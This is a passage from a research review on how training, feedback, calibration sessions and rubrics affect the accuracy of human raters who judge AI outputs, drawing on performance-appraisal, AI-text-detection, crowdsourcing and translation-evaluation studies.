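Draft 2 is dangerous because it is clear and short, yet it leads raters to agree fully on the answer the developer didn't want. The developer could detect this only by comparing the raters' answers with a reference label fixed before the trial. The same comparison would show that draft 3 solved the problem.

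Each addition covers a case that raters disagreed on or got wrong. Further sentences about indentation or variable names would be worth adding only if raters got cases involving them wrong.

Raters from the trials already know the developer's reasoning, so the final test needs new raters and new items. Half of the raters would work from draft 1 and half from draft 4, and the developer would compare both groups' labels with labels set in advance. Such a test needs a fair number of items. Webber calculated that it would take 215 documents under each set of instructions to have an 80% chance of detecting a kappa difference of 0.23. Detecting half that difference would take roughly four times as many.

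## Do worked examples and feedback teach raters to judge better?

Besides giving raters a guideline, a developer can have them practice on cases with known answers and show them their mistakes. OpenAI did this in 2020, but it changed too much else at the same time to isolate the effect of practice. The largest body of controlled evidence comes from research on training managers to rate their employees, a much older subject.

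### Training people to rate job performance

In a typical experiment, volunteers watch videos of someone at work and score that person on several qualities, such as leadership or decisiveness. Experts score the same videos, and researchers measure accuracy by how closely the volunteers' scores match the experts'.

Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, reviewed this research and sorted the training into four types. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, describe what each involves:

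- **Rater error training** warns people about common biases. These include leniency, which means scoring everyone too high, and halo, which means letting one strong or weak quality affect the scores for all the others. The trainer defines each bias and uses numerical examples to show how it distorts scores.
- **Performance dimension training** explains what each dimension means, and may have raters help to design or review the scale.
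- **Behavioral observation training** teaches people to watch closely and remember what they saw, for example by taking notes.
- **Frame-of-reference training** gives raters a common standard by having them practice on cases that experts have already scored.

A frame-of-reference session usually goes like this:

1. The trainer goes through the dimensions and the scale.
2. The trainer describes behavior that would earn a low, a middling and a high score on each dimension.
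3. The raters watch a practice video and score it.
4. The trainer reveals the experts' scores, explains the reasons for them, and discusses any differences with the raters.

The same steps would work for AI answers. Suppose a user asks for three vegetarian foods that are rich in iron, and the model suggests lentils, tofu and tuna in a neat list with a short note on each. A new rater gives the answer 6 out of 7 for following the request, because it lists three foods that all contain iron. The trainer then reveals that the reference score is 3, because tuna is not vegetarian. The rater learns that neat presentation does not make up for breaking a condition the user set, and can apply this to other answers.

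Researchers usually report the benefit of training as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the trained and untrained groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues give these figures from the two main meta-analyses, that of Woehr and Huffcutt and an update, Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*:

| Training | Meta-analysis | What improved | Effect size (*d*) |
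|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-of-reference | Woehr and Huffcutt | Accuracy of ratings | 0.83 |
| Frame-of-reference | Roch and colleagues | Accuracy of ratings | 0.50 |
| Behavioral observation | Woehr and Huffcutt | Accuracy of ratings | 0.77 |
| Behavioral observation | Woehr and Huffcutt | Accuracy of observation | 0.49 |

If accuracy follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.83 means the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters, and an effect of 0.50 means about 69%. For frame-of-reference training, 0.50 is probably the better estimate because Roch and colleagues included over four times as many studies. Few studies have tested behavioral observation training, so its effect of 0.77 is less certain.

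Roch and colleagues also found that the benefit depended on how researchers defined accuracy. It was largest for behavioral accuracy, which is whether raters correctly recall what the person did, and for Borman's differential accuracy, which is how well a rater's scores on each dimension rise and fall with the experts' scores from one person to the next. If the experts give three people 2, 4 and 6 for leadership and a rater gives them 3, 5 and 7, the rater's differential accuracy is perfect even though every score is a point too high. Only the order of the two answers matters in a preference comparison, so this is the kind of improvement a developer would want.

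Training may be less effective at making raters equally harsh. *Effects of Rater Training on the Assessment of L2 English Oral Proficiency* reports that raters of spoken English ranked speakers more consistently after training, but differed more in how severe they were. Such differences matter less when one rater compares two answers than when raters score answers one at a time, because a harsh rater is harsh on both answers.

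### Why warnings about bias can backfire

Warning raters about bias changes their scores, but it does not reliably make the scores more accurate and can make them less accurate.

Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training*, describes a 1980 experiment by Bernardin and Pence. They randomly assigned 72 students to error training, an early form of frame-of-reference training, or no training. The students then scored two instructors on 13 dimensions. Those who had learned about halo and leniency showed less of both, but their scores were significantly less accurate than those of the students with no training at all. (The reference scores came from another group of raters whose expertise the paper didn't establish.)

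In other experiments, training that reduced halo neither harmed nor improved accuracy on its own. Borman (1979), in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, had 123 students rate videotaped performances, and training reduced halo without improving accuracy. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither. Accuracy training, a form of frame-of-reference training, made ratings more accurate. Error training reduced halo but did not affect accuracy, and people who received both were less accurate than those who received only accuracy training.

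This is probably because raters learn to produce scores that look unbiased. Suppose an employee is excellent at everything, and the experts give 6 out of 7 on all three dimensions. A rater who has just heard about halo may think three identical scores look careless and change them to 7, 6 and 5. This reduces the halo in the scores but makes two of the three wrong.

*Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, a meta-analysis of ten studies, found an average correlation of only 0.05 between measures of rater errors, such as leniency, and measures of accuracy. So a developer who monitors only how lenient raters are or how widely they spread their scores learns very little about which raters are accurate.

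Warnings to raters of AI outputs carry a similar risk. Some raters who are warned not to favor long answers may start marking down answers that need to be long. Practice cases could prevent this by including both a long answer that deserves to win and one that deserves to lose. Parmar and colleagues found that people copy the pattern of the examples in their instructions, which is another reason to vary the cases.

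### Which part of the training works?

Frame-of-reference training combines explanation, practice and feedback. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, separated these parts and compared them with a control group. Repeated practice improved accuracy, and feedback on the practice ratings improved it further. The explanation made raters agree with one another more, but did not make them more accurate than the control group.

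In McCusker and Hauenstein's experiment, explaining the standards to raters increased their agreement but not their accuracy. A team that sees agreement rise after explaining its standards to new raters may therefore not have made them more accurate.

Some evidence on explanation is more positive. Hartog (1991), in *A systematic evaluation of the components of frame-of-reference training*, also tried to separate the effects of the training's parts. Where the training worked best, the apparent causes were discussion among the participants and feedback that gave the experts' scores and the reasons for them. An explanation may help more when it accompanies the correction of a particular mistake than when it comes before the rater has made any.

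Rosales Sánchez and colleagues tested a program that combined all four types of training. Among 85 psychology students, the group that took it came closer than the other groups to the experts' ratings of an employee's main tasks. That seems to conflict with Pulakos's finding that adding error training to accuracy training did harm. But the combined program covered everything the other programs did, so its raters may have benefited from more training. Each group also had only 15 to 19 students.

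Frame-of-reference training does not always help. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying, and reported no significant effect on the assessment tools. A study of that size would miss an effect of 0.50 more than half the time, so the result doesn't contradict the meta-analyses. But the surgeons may also have already shared a standard for a good knot, leaving training little to add.

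*Rapid evidence assessment of the research literature* (Barends, Janssen and Marenco, 2016) cites a meta-analysis of feedback on performance in general, not on rating in particular. Feedback usually helped, but it made performance worse in more than a third of the studies. People were likely to turn their attention away from the task if the feedback threatened their self-esteem. A trainer might cause this by going through a rater's mistakes in front of colleagues.

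Feedback also requires somebody to prepare the right answers. *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy* (Attali, 2020) notes that essay raters rarely get immediate feedback, because producing it takes too much effort.

### Three practice rounds with GPT-3 text

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested whether short training helps raters tell text written by language models from text written by people. The correct answer was known for every passage. The passages were stories, local news articles and recipes, each a little over 100 words long. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk read five passages and marked each as definitely human, possibly human, possibly machine or definitely machine.

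Untrained raters identified the source correctly 57.9% of the time when the machine text came from OpenAI's GPT-2 and 49.9% when it came from GPT-3, its larger successor. Guessing would give 50%. The raters tended to underestimate GPT-3 and called about two-thirds of the passages human.

The raters' reasons often contradicted each other. Some took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author and others as a sign of a machine. One rater attributed a GPT-3 story to a person because the pirate in it would rather be at home with his wife and son than at sea, a wish the rater thought a machine would not understand.

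Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of training, each with new raters:

- **Instructions** told raters that repetition and factual errors could be useful clues, and that grammar, spelling and style could mislead them.
- **Examples** gave raters three practice rounds. After each guess, they saw the right answer and a short explanation of the clues in the text.
- **Paired examples** used the same three passages, but placed each beside a passage from the other source that began with the same prompt. Raters guessed which one was the machine's, then saw the answer and explanation.

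About 390 raters took part in each condition, or 130 for each kind of text:

| Training | Stories | News | Recipes | Overall accuracy | Answers marked "definitely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Instructions | 50% | 56% | 50% | 52% | 49% |
| Examples | 57% | 53% | 56% | 55% | 65% |
| Paired examples | 56% | 52% | 51% | 53% | 53% |

Across all three types of text, only the examples condition was significantly better than no training, with an effect size of 0.25. The gain was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately, but each of those tests had only a third of the raters and so was more likely to miss a real gain. The gain was largest for stories, perhaps because the examples corrected a belief that machines can't write creatively.

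Agreement between raters remained very low in every condition, with Krippendorff's alpha never above 0.11. Higher agreement also did not mean higher accuracy. On stories, the instructions produced the highest agreement in the experiment, but accuracy was only 50%.

The examples changed what raters paid attention to. Clark and colleagues classified the reasons in 150 comments from untrained raters and 150 from raters who had seen examples. The share of reasons about form, such as grammar and style, fell from 47% to 33%, while the share about content rose from 25% to 50%. Reasons based on what machines can or can't write fell from 28% to 18%. Content was more useful to check because GPT-3 wrote fluently and its mistakes were more often in the meaning. Accuracy still rose by only about five points.

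Raters' confidence rose more than their accuracy. After the examples, raters marked 65% of their answers "definitely", compared with 50% without training, yet they were still wrong almost half the time. Three practice rounds may make people feel trained without teaching them much. If a developer had asked these raters whether the training helped, their answers might have been misleadingly positive.

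### Feedback after every answer

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, gave people much more practice. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the first 500 words of Czech texts of many kinds and asked it to continue each in the same style. They paired about 100 words of each AI continuation with a passage of similar length from the author's own continuation. Each of 254 native Czech speakers saw 17 pairs, tried to identify the human-written text in each, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

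A randomly chosen group learned after every pair whether they were right and which text was which. The researchers didn't explain the answers or suggest any clues. The other group saw their results only at the end.

The group with feedback was correct 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the group without it. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each trial in the feedback group and did not rise significantly in the other. At the feedback group's rate, someone who started at 55% accuracy would reach about 74% by the seventeenth pair, although actual results fluctuated a lot from trial to trial.

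Feedback mainly seems to have helped people drop false assumptions. Participants found the AI-written text easier to read in roughly 70% of pairs, but tended to assume a human had written the more readable text. They also expected AI text to be formal and static. Several people without feedback were wrong on most pairs, probably because they kept applying the same wrong rule. The feedback group had no such cluster, and its members could see early on that a rule was failing.

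Feedback also made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Both groups were about equally confident on average (4.2 with feedback and 4.3 without), but people without feedback made the most errors when they were most certain, and they did worse than chance at the top of the confidence scale. With feedback, people who felt certain were usually right. A project that gives more weight to strong preferences could therefore be favoring some of the least accurate judgments of untrained raters.

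People who used AI often were no better at the task than those who rarely did, probably because people seldom find out in everyday use whether their guess about a text's author was right.

### Why the two results can't be compared directly

It would be tempting to conclude that feedback on every item is worth ten points and a few examples are worth five. But the experiments differed in almost every respect:

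| | Clark and colleagues | Milička and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3 | GPT-4o |
| Language | English | Czech |
| Participants | Crowd workers | Mostly volunteers and students from a university's pool |
| Task | Judge one text at a time | Choose between two texts |
| Practice with answers | Three rounds, with explanations | Up to 17 rounds, without explanations |
| When accuracy was measured | After training | During training |
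| Accuracy without training | 50% | 55.4% |

Several of these differences could affect how much people learn. Milička and colleagues cite earlier work in which people were more accurate with pairs than with single texts. Pairs also make feedback more informative because the right and wrong answers are side by side. A model may leave more clues in Czech, which has less training data than English. Crowd workers who earn a fixed sum for a task have a reason to hurry. The 65.1% that Milička and colleagues report is an average over all the trials, so it includes early guesses from people who had barely begun to learn.

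The amount of practice may explain part of the gap. At the rate of learning in the Czech experiment, three rounds of feedback would have raised accuracy from 55% to only about 59%. A developer who gives new raters three examples and sees little improvement may have stopped too early. Testing this would require varying only the number of practice rounds.

### When a semester isn't enough

Longer training does not guarantee good judgments. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had 24 linguistics and translation students spend a semester learning to label evaluative language in human-written TED talks. The students decided whether each sentence expressed an evaluation and, if so, whether it was an emotion ("affect"), an assessment of someone's behavior or character ("judgement") or an assessment of a thing ("appreciation"). They did homework,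 practiced in pairs and went over difficult examples in class.

Two students then labeled each of 22 talks. Their agreement on whether a sentence was evaluative exceeded a kappa of 0.50 for only four of the eleven subjects the talks covered. Their agreement on the type of evaluation, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from slightly below zero to 0.54. When a speaker said "I think it's been a weird 100 years," one student labeled it as appreciation, because the speaker was assessing a period of time, and the other labeled it as judgement.

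The researchers used one experienced linguist's labels for 440 sentences as the reference. The students agreed with each other about as well on entertainment talks as on any other subject, but when the researchers included the linguist's labels, agreement on those talks was among the lowest of all subjects. The students had apparently come to share an interpretation that differed from the linguist's.

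The experiment had no untrained group, so it can't show that the training failed. Untrained students might have done even worse. Most of the students were also working in a foreign language. But part of the problem was the guideline, which told students to label the overall meaning of a sentence without specifying whether to go by what the speaker stated or implied. Practice can teach people to apply a distinction only if someone has defined it. Students could discuss a difficult sentence at length in class and still disagree about the next one.

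Gated instruction, which Liu and colleagues introduced for crowd workers in 2016, combines an interactive tutorial, feedback on mistakes during practice, and screening to check that workers have learned the material. If labels improve, workers may have learned more, or the weaker ones may never have reached the paid task. To measure how much the teaching contributes, a developer has to count everyone who started the tutorial, including those who failed.

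### How long do the gains last, and do they carry over to new models?

Neither Clark and colleagues nor Milička and colleagues tested people again days or weeks later, but research on job ratings suggests that some effects of training can last. Raczynski describes a 1975 experiment in which Latham, Wexley and Pursell had people rate videotaped job interviews and discuss the errors they might make. Six months later, those people still made fewer of these errors than an untrained group. The researchers measured errors by testing whether irrelevant details, such as a strong start to an interview, changed the ratings. They did not compare the ratings with those of experts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trained group remained more accurate.

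Rosales Sánchez and colleagues tested people before training, immediately afterwards and a month later. On a test that asked which events had occurred in a short film, scores rose each time, whatever training people had received. Some of the gain in any before-and-after study may therefore come from taking the same kind of test again, and a developer needs an untrained group to separate that gain from the effect of training.

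Raters may find it harder to apply a skill to a new model than to remember it. Clark and colleagues' untrained raters did somewhat better than chance with GPT-2 and no better than chance with GPT-3. Many still looked for bad grammar and awkward style, which were largely gone from the newer model's text. Training could create the same problem if it teaches raters to recognize the patterns of one model. Participants in the Czech experiment saw text from a single version of GPT-4o, all produced with the same prompt, so they may have learned how that model responds to that prompt and little about AI text in general.

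The AI models that raters judge keep changing, so a rater trained on answers with obvious fabrications may miss the subtler errors of the next version. Lessons about the standard, such as how much one false claim should lower a score, will probably carry over better than lessons about a particular model's typical mistakes. A developer could check whether training carries over by training raters on one model's answers and testing them on another's, with some of the tests a month or more later.

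### Is spotting AI text like judging its quality?

People do both tasks better when they read carefully and worse when they rely on surface features, so the shift from form to content in Clark and colleagues' experiment would probably help raters find factual errors. The Czech results on confidence may also apply more widely, since people doing either task seldom find out that they judged wrongly.

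Detecting AI-written text is unusually well suited to training because the trainer has a record of which texts GPT-4o wrote, so participants have no grounds to dispute the feedback. But when raters are learning to judge which of two answers is more helpful, the feedback is only as good as the trainer's own judgment. If the trainer overvalues confident answers, successful training will teach all the raters to do the same.

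Identifying the author and judging readability can also require different choices. In the Czech experiment, people usually found the AI-written text more readable, so to identify the human author they often had to choose the text they found less readable. Feedback made them better at identifying the author, but the groups with and without feedback did not differ significantly in how often they found the human text more readable. This kind of feedback probably would not help a rater whose job is to judge readability.

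Ratings of job performance resemble quality judgments more closely, because they also involve several dimensions and a standard set by experts. But a rater scoring someone's performance in a video of a meeting can see most of what they need in the video. An AI answer about tax law or a drug interaction may contain an error that raters can't spot unless they know the subject or look it up. Frame-of-reference training can teach raters how heavily to penalize such an error, but it can't give them the subject knowledge they need to find it.

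## Do calibration sessions make raters right, or only make them agree?

A trainer needs answers that somebody has already settled. For the hard cases in a new rating project there may be none, and a calibration session is often where the team works them out. Suppose a user asks for a polite email to a landlord about a broken boiler, and the model adds that the heating failed on Monday, which the user never said. A full session would deal with this answer in six steps:

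1. **Rate alone.** Three raters score the email from 1 to 7 without talking. Two give it 6 and one gives it 3.
2. **Compare.** The organizer puts the scores side by side and picks out the items with the widest gaps.
3. **Discuss.** The two who gave a 6 thought the date made the email more convincing. The third thought the model had invented a fact.
4. **Rule.** The person who owns the guideline decides that an answer can score at most 4 if it contains an invented detail that the user might send without noticing.
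5. **Change the text.** The owner adds the rule to the guideline, with the email as an example.
6. **Rate alone again.** The raters score new items. These include a job application with an invented degree, a letter that leaves a blank for the date, and a short story, where the user wants the model to make things up.

If the raters scored the boiler email again after the ruling, none of them would give it more than a 4, whether they understood the rule or only remembered the decision. Remembering the decision won't help a rater score the job application, and a rater who has learned to punish anything made up will wrongly mark down the story. Only the last step can show whether anyone learned the rule.

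### Why agreement can rise

Raters can come to agree because they learn the intended rule, or because they defer to the most confident person in the room. Deference can last for one item, or it can leave the whole group with that person's mistaken rule:

| What happened in the session | Agreement on discussed items | Agreement on new items | Accuracy on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters gave way on that item only | Rises | Stays the same | Stays the same |
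| Raters adopted one person's mistaken rule | Rises | Rises | Stays the same or falls |
| Raters learned the intended rule | Rises | Rises | Rises |

Developers can't distinguish the last two cases by measuring agreement alone, even on new items. They have to measure accuracy against labels the group has not seen. The guideline's owner should set those labels before the raters start on the new items. If the discussion has changed the owner's mind, the owner has to label the new items under the revised guideline, still without seeing the raters' answers.

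After their joint review, the two students in Webber's main legal experiment agreed almost perfectly with each other, but only one had moved significantly closer to the official labels, perhaps by giving way to the other. In a smaller, earlier trial, they consulted each other about what counted as relevant for one batch of documents and judged another batch from the topic statement alone. Their kappa with each other was higher for the batch they discussed (0.325 versus 0.229), but their kappa with the official labels was lower (0.220 versus 0.557 for one student, 0.325 versus 0.417 for the other). The larger drop just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053), so it may be due to chance.

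### Discussion corrects the items people discuss

For *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues recruited 316 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers for two tasks. One was to decide whether a product review was sarcastic, and the other was to use a written definition to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. After labeling ten items alone, workers joined groups of three in which one person had labeled an item differently from the other two. They discussed the item by text chat in two rounds, and then each privately chose a final label or marked the item "irresolvable".

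The researchers measured accuracy on 25 of the sentences about places, for which they had reference labels. Workers who had discussed the sentences were significantly more accurate than workers giving their first answers. Workers who reconsidered their answers without discussing them were not significantly more accurate, even if they could see how the others had voted, but these two comparison groups had only 24 and 26 people. The analysis also left out "irresolvable" answers, which would exaggerate the benefit of discussion if it led people to give up on the hardest sentences.

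Groups that began two against one ended with the majority's label about as often as they did not. Schaekermann and colleagues take this as a sign that workers did not blindly follow the majority. It is weak evidence, because the groups that "did not" include those that never settled the item, and following the majority is no fault when the majority is right. Two other results bear more directly on deference:

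- Groups were more likely to reach the right answer when one member wrote much more than the others. A dominant voice therefore did no obvious harm here, perhaps because the person with the most to say often had the best argument.
- Groups were more likely to settle on a wrong answer when members thought the item called for expertise they lacked. People who doubt their own knowledge may give way too easily.

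Groups also settled fewer items when members attributed their disagreement to a vague definition. More discussion can't supply a missing definition, so a session needs someone with the authority to set one.

*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) compared live discussion with reading a single written counterargument. Workers judged 23 difficult sentences about where people had lived. Average accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points among 38 workers who chatted one-on-one with someone who disagreed, and by 6.8 points among 12 who read one justification for the opposite answer and reconsidered. This experiment and the previous one used sentences from the same earlier study, so the two are not fully independent.

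In a second task, a word puzzle with about seven to ten possible answers, discussion raised the accuracy of 12 workers from 66.7% to 98.8%. The researchers had checked that each puzzle had one best answer, so a worker who found it could show a partner why the others failed. Raters who disagree about which of two AI answers is more helpful often can't prove their choice this way.

Each discussion of a sentence took an average of 225 seconds of worker time, compared with 14 seconds for reading a counterargument and reconsidering. The 2019 version of *Cicero* reports that discussion was still 5 points ahead at equal cost after the researchers combined several workers' answers. It recommends discussion for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions, and suggests that for ordinary training data it may be cheaper to collect more labels and accept the noise.

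Ho and Yin (2018), in *Working in Pairs*, found similar gains when pairs of workers told huskies from malamutes, read license plates or transcribed speech. For the dog photos, they also combined workers' labels by majority vote. As they added workers, the share of wrong labels leveled off near 20% when people worked alone and near 10% when they talked in pairs. Discussion therefore removed about half of the errors that voting could not, which helps where raters share a mistake.

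### Less of the gain carries over to new items

Workers in *Cicero*'s pilot studies said they understood the task much better after discussing it. Chen and colleagues tested this by having workers answer new questions alone. On four new sentences, accuracy was 66.7% for workers who had seen no arguments, 69.3% for those who had read a counterargument and 73.9% for those who had held discussions. On one new puzzle, it was 46.7% without discussion and 52.0% with it. None of the differences was statistically significant, but a test with so few questions could easily miss a gain of this size.

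The chat logs suggest why the gain might be smaller on new questions. When workers changed their minds about a sentence, 79% of the time an argument about that sentence had convinced them, and only 18% of the time they had learned something about the rules.

Ho and Yin tested carry-over on a larger scale. In their first three tasks, which involved 1,020 participants in total, people who had discussed two items did no better on the next two, which they did alone, than people who had discussed nothing. The researchers then switched to a task in which workers chose which of two meals had more of a nutrient such as protein. They varied whether the later questions covered the same topic and whether workers saw an expert's explanation after their discussion:

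| Later questions | Expert explanation after discussion | Workers | Better solo work afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same topic | No | 386 | No |
| Random topic | Yes | 432 | No |
| Same topic | Yes | 334 | Yes |

A pair might work out that pancakes with peanut butter have more protein than pancakes with banana, but then get stuck when one member has to compare peanut butter with cream cheese. The expert's explanation gave the general point that nuts are a good source of protein.

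In a follow-up with 494 workers, everyone got the expert's explanation, but only some discussed the questions first. On later questions, the workers who had held discussions were wrong 27.3% of the time and the others 22.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The earlier improvement therefore probably came from the explanation, which suggests that raters learn more from the expert's ruling and reasons than from discussion. However, workers discussed only two questions each, and longer practice might teach more.

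### What a meeting adds to written explanations

Exam boards have held calibration sessions, which they call standardization meetings, for much longer than AI developers have. In *Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking?*, Raikes, Fidler and Gill (2010) recruited 24 examiners, half of them new to the work, to mark short answers and essays from a British psychology exam. All the examiners marked practice answers, read a senior examiner's marks with written explanations, and discussed a further batch with that examiner by phone. Half of the examiners, chosen at random, also attended a meeting. Everyone then marked new answers independently, and the researchers compared their marks with the senior examiners'.

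Marks moved closer to the reference marks in almost every case, with or without the meeting. They also improved on similar questions that the training had not covered. Attending the meeting helped slightly on the shortest questions, but on the essays, new examiners who did not attend improved more. On one four-mark question, accuracy got worse after the training, and the meeting had a particularly bad effect on new examiners. Raikes and colleagues call the benefit of the meeting "variable, small and questionable". Every group in their experiment received some training, so practice alone may explain some of the general improvement.

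*What makes marking reliable?* (Baird, Greatorex and Bell, 2004) similarly found that neither sample scripts nor discussion made exam marking more reliable. The examiners were experienced, so they may have had little to learn. Raikes and colleagues describe another experiment in which a meeting helped experienced examiners much less than it helped maths and physics graduates with no marking experience, at least on the questions that took the most complex judgment.

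Ofqual's *Standardisation methods, mark schemes, and their impact on marking reliability* (2014), a literature review for England's exam regulator, describes the evidence about which features of training improve accuracy as "neither coherent nor strong". In one American study it covers, in-person training took about three times as long as online training and produced marking of similar quality. In at least one other study, the examiners whose marking improved disliked the training, while those whose marking did not improve liked it. Asking raters whether a session was useful is therefore a poor way to evaluate it.

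Meetings may still be worthwhile because they improve the guideline. In experiments by Pradhan and colleagues, workers became much more accurate when their instructions included decisions on ambiguous cases, even though they hadn't helped make those decisions. If a dozen raters find a gap in the guideline during a meeting and its owner revises the text to cover it, thousands of other raters can benefit.

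### Revising another rater's marks

Raters can also correct each other without meeting. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to review existing error marks on machine-translated news. Under MQM, a scheme for recording translation errors, a rater highlights each error and gives it a type and a severity. The translators could delete, change or add marks, and did not know where the existing ones came from.

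Revisers did find more errors. The table shows what they deleted and added as a share of the original marks, first for Chinese to English and then for English to German:

| Source of the first marks | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|
| The same rater | 11%, 10% | 30%, 41% |
| Another rater | 25%, 21% | 59%, 55% |
| A language model | 29%, 25% | 174%, 202% |

Even raters revising their own marks added far more than they removed, so their first pass had apparently missed many errors. The figures in the last row are high partly because the automatic marks came from older models, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Human raters working from scratch had marked 2.7 times as many errors as these systems.

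Adding marks doesn't necessarily make them more accurate, and Riley and colleagues had no reference labels to check them against. Instead, they compared the final marks of raters who had never seen each other's work. These raters agreed more often on which translation was better after both sets of marks had been revised. The agreement score rose from 0.526 to 0.566 for Chinese to English and from 0.572 to 0.659 for English to German. Deference can't explain the rise, because neither side had seen the other's marks, but a habit shared by all the translators could.

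To test for deference directly, the researchers also added false marks, each labeled a major error, to one or two randomly chosen words that no earlier rater had faulted. Revisers left 13% of the false marks unchanged in the Chinese-to-English texts and 25% in the English-to-German ones. Most revisers caught nearly all of them, but one kept 79%.

### Testing a session in an AI rating project

Practice guides recommend calibration sessions, but there is very little controlled evidence about them in AI rating programs. In the experiments above, only the translators judged AI outputs, and they never discussed their ratings. The other raters labeled sentences, photos or meals, or marked exams, and most of these tasks had a clear right answer.

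A developer could test a session on its own raters by copying the design of the exam experiment. A random half of the raters would attend, and the other half would get the same rulings and reasons in writing. Everyone would then rate new items alone, and the developer would check both halves' ratings against labels that neither half had seen. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 80% accuracy, the developer would need about 290 judgments from each half, or somewhat more if many raters judge the same few items.

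The organizer can also make deference less likely. Schaekermann and colleagues gave workers pseudonyms, had them commit to an answer before the discussion, and hid each person's final answer from the others until everyone had chosen. But their payment scheme encouraged deference, because it offered a bonus for each item on which the whole group chose the correct answer. An outvoted rater who was sure of being right would have earned no bonus by holding out. Paying each rater for individual accuracy on the new items would remove that incentive to defer.

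## Do rubrics make ratings more accurate?

Even a rater who has learned the guideline and practiced applying it has to turn what they notice about an answer into a score. A developer can decide part of this in advance by writing a rubric that lists what to look for and, often, how much each item counts.

### Four forms of rubric

The simplest rubric is a scale with a description of each level. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, used a scale from 1 to 5. A 5 means the answer is entirely accurate and fits the request perfectly. A 3 means it relates to the question but lacks critical details or contains inaccuracies, and a 1 means it is irrelevant. The rater still gives one overall rating, and the descriptions only define the numbers.

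A checklist splits the judgment into yes-or-no questions. One prompt in the same test requests ten one-sentence hotel reviews from different customers, five positive and five negative, followed by a two-sentence summary. Its checklist has eight questions, including whether there are exactly ten reviews and whether each is one sentence long. If a single review runs to two sentences, the rater has to answer no to the question about length. The score is the share of questions answered yes.

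Criteria can also carry different weights. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical answers, has 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Physicians wrote the criteria and gave each a value between −10 and +10 points, so an answer gains points for content it should include and loses points for content it should avoid.

In the fourth form, raters mark errors in the text itself, as translators do under the MQM scheme. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, counted 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a segment (usually a sentence) too garbled to mark. Minor punctuation errors counted only 0.1, but leaving the comma out of "Let's eat, grandma" was a major error because it changes the meaning. Raters marked at most five errors per segment, so scores ran from 0 (perfect) to 25. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and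 chose 5 because it best combined stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart, not as an estimate of how much worse a major error is for a reader.

### Scoring one answer

A rubric with weighted criteria usually produces a score by this formula:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}$$

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of a criterion, and *mᵢ* is 1 if the rater judges that the answer meets it and 0 if not. The top of the fraction is the points earned and the bottom is the points available. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical summaries in Google's search results, divided points earned by points available in this way, using HealthBench's criteria. A plain checklist uses the same formula with every weight set to 1.

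Suppose a user has burned a finger on a hot pan, and the model replies: "Hold it under cool running water for 20 minutes, then rub butter on it." An invented rubric might give this result:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises cooling the burn under running water | +8 | Yes | 8 |
| Explains when to see a doctor | +5 | No | 0 |
| Advises covering the burn with a clean dressing | +3 | No | 0 |
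| Uses words a layperson would understand | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Recommends a home remedy that can harm a burn | −6 | Yes | −6 |

The answer earns 4 of the 18 available points (22%). A rater who doesn't know that butter is bad for burns would give it 10 points (56%). This rater would know from the rubric to look for harmful remedies, but not which remedies are harmful.

### Translators who marked errors

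Some of the best evidence for structured rating comes from translation. Freitag and colleagues had people re-rate news translations from WMT 2020, a machine translation competition. Each of the two language directions they studied had ten sets of translations, some by human translators. The competition's own raters had given each segment an overall score from 0 to 100. They were crowd workers for Chinese to English, and a mix of researchers and translators for English to German.

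Freitag and colleagues collected three more sets of ratings. Crowd workers scored each segment on a scale from 0 to 6 with descriptions of the levels, six professional translators per language direction used the same scale, and six other professionals marked errors under MQM. The table shows where each group ranked the human translations and the Spearman correlation between the group's full ranking and the MQM ranking, calculated from the published ranks. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

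| Raters and method | English to German: human translations | Correlation with MQM | Chinese to English: human translations | Correlation with MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition's raters, 0–100 | 1st, 4th, 10th | 0.43 | 9th of 9 (one not rated) | −0.05 |
| Crowd workers, 0–6 | 1st, 2nd, 5th | 0.90 | 2nd, 7th | 0.32 |
| Professionals, 0–6 | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | 0.99 | 1st, 2nd | 1.00 |
| Other professionals, MQM | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | – | 1st, 2nd | – |

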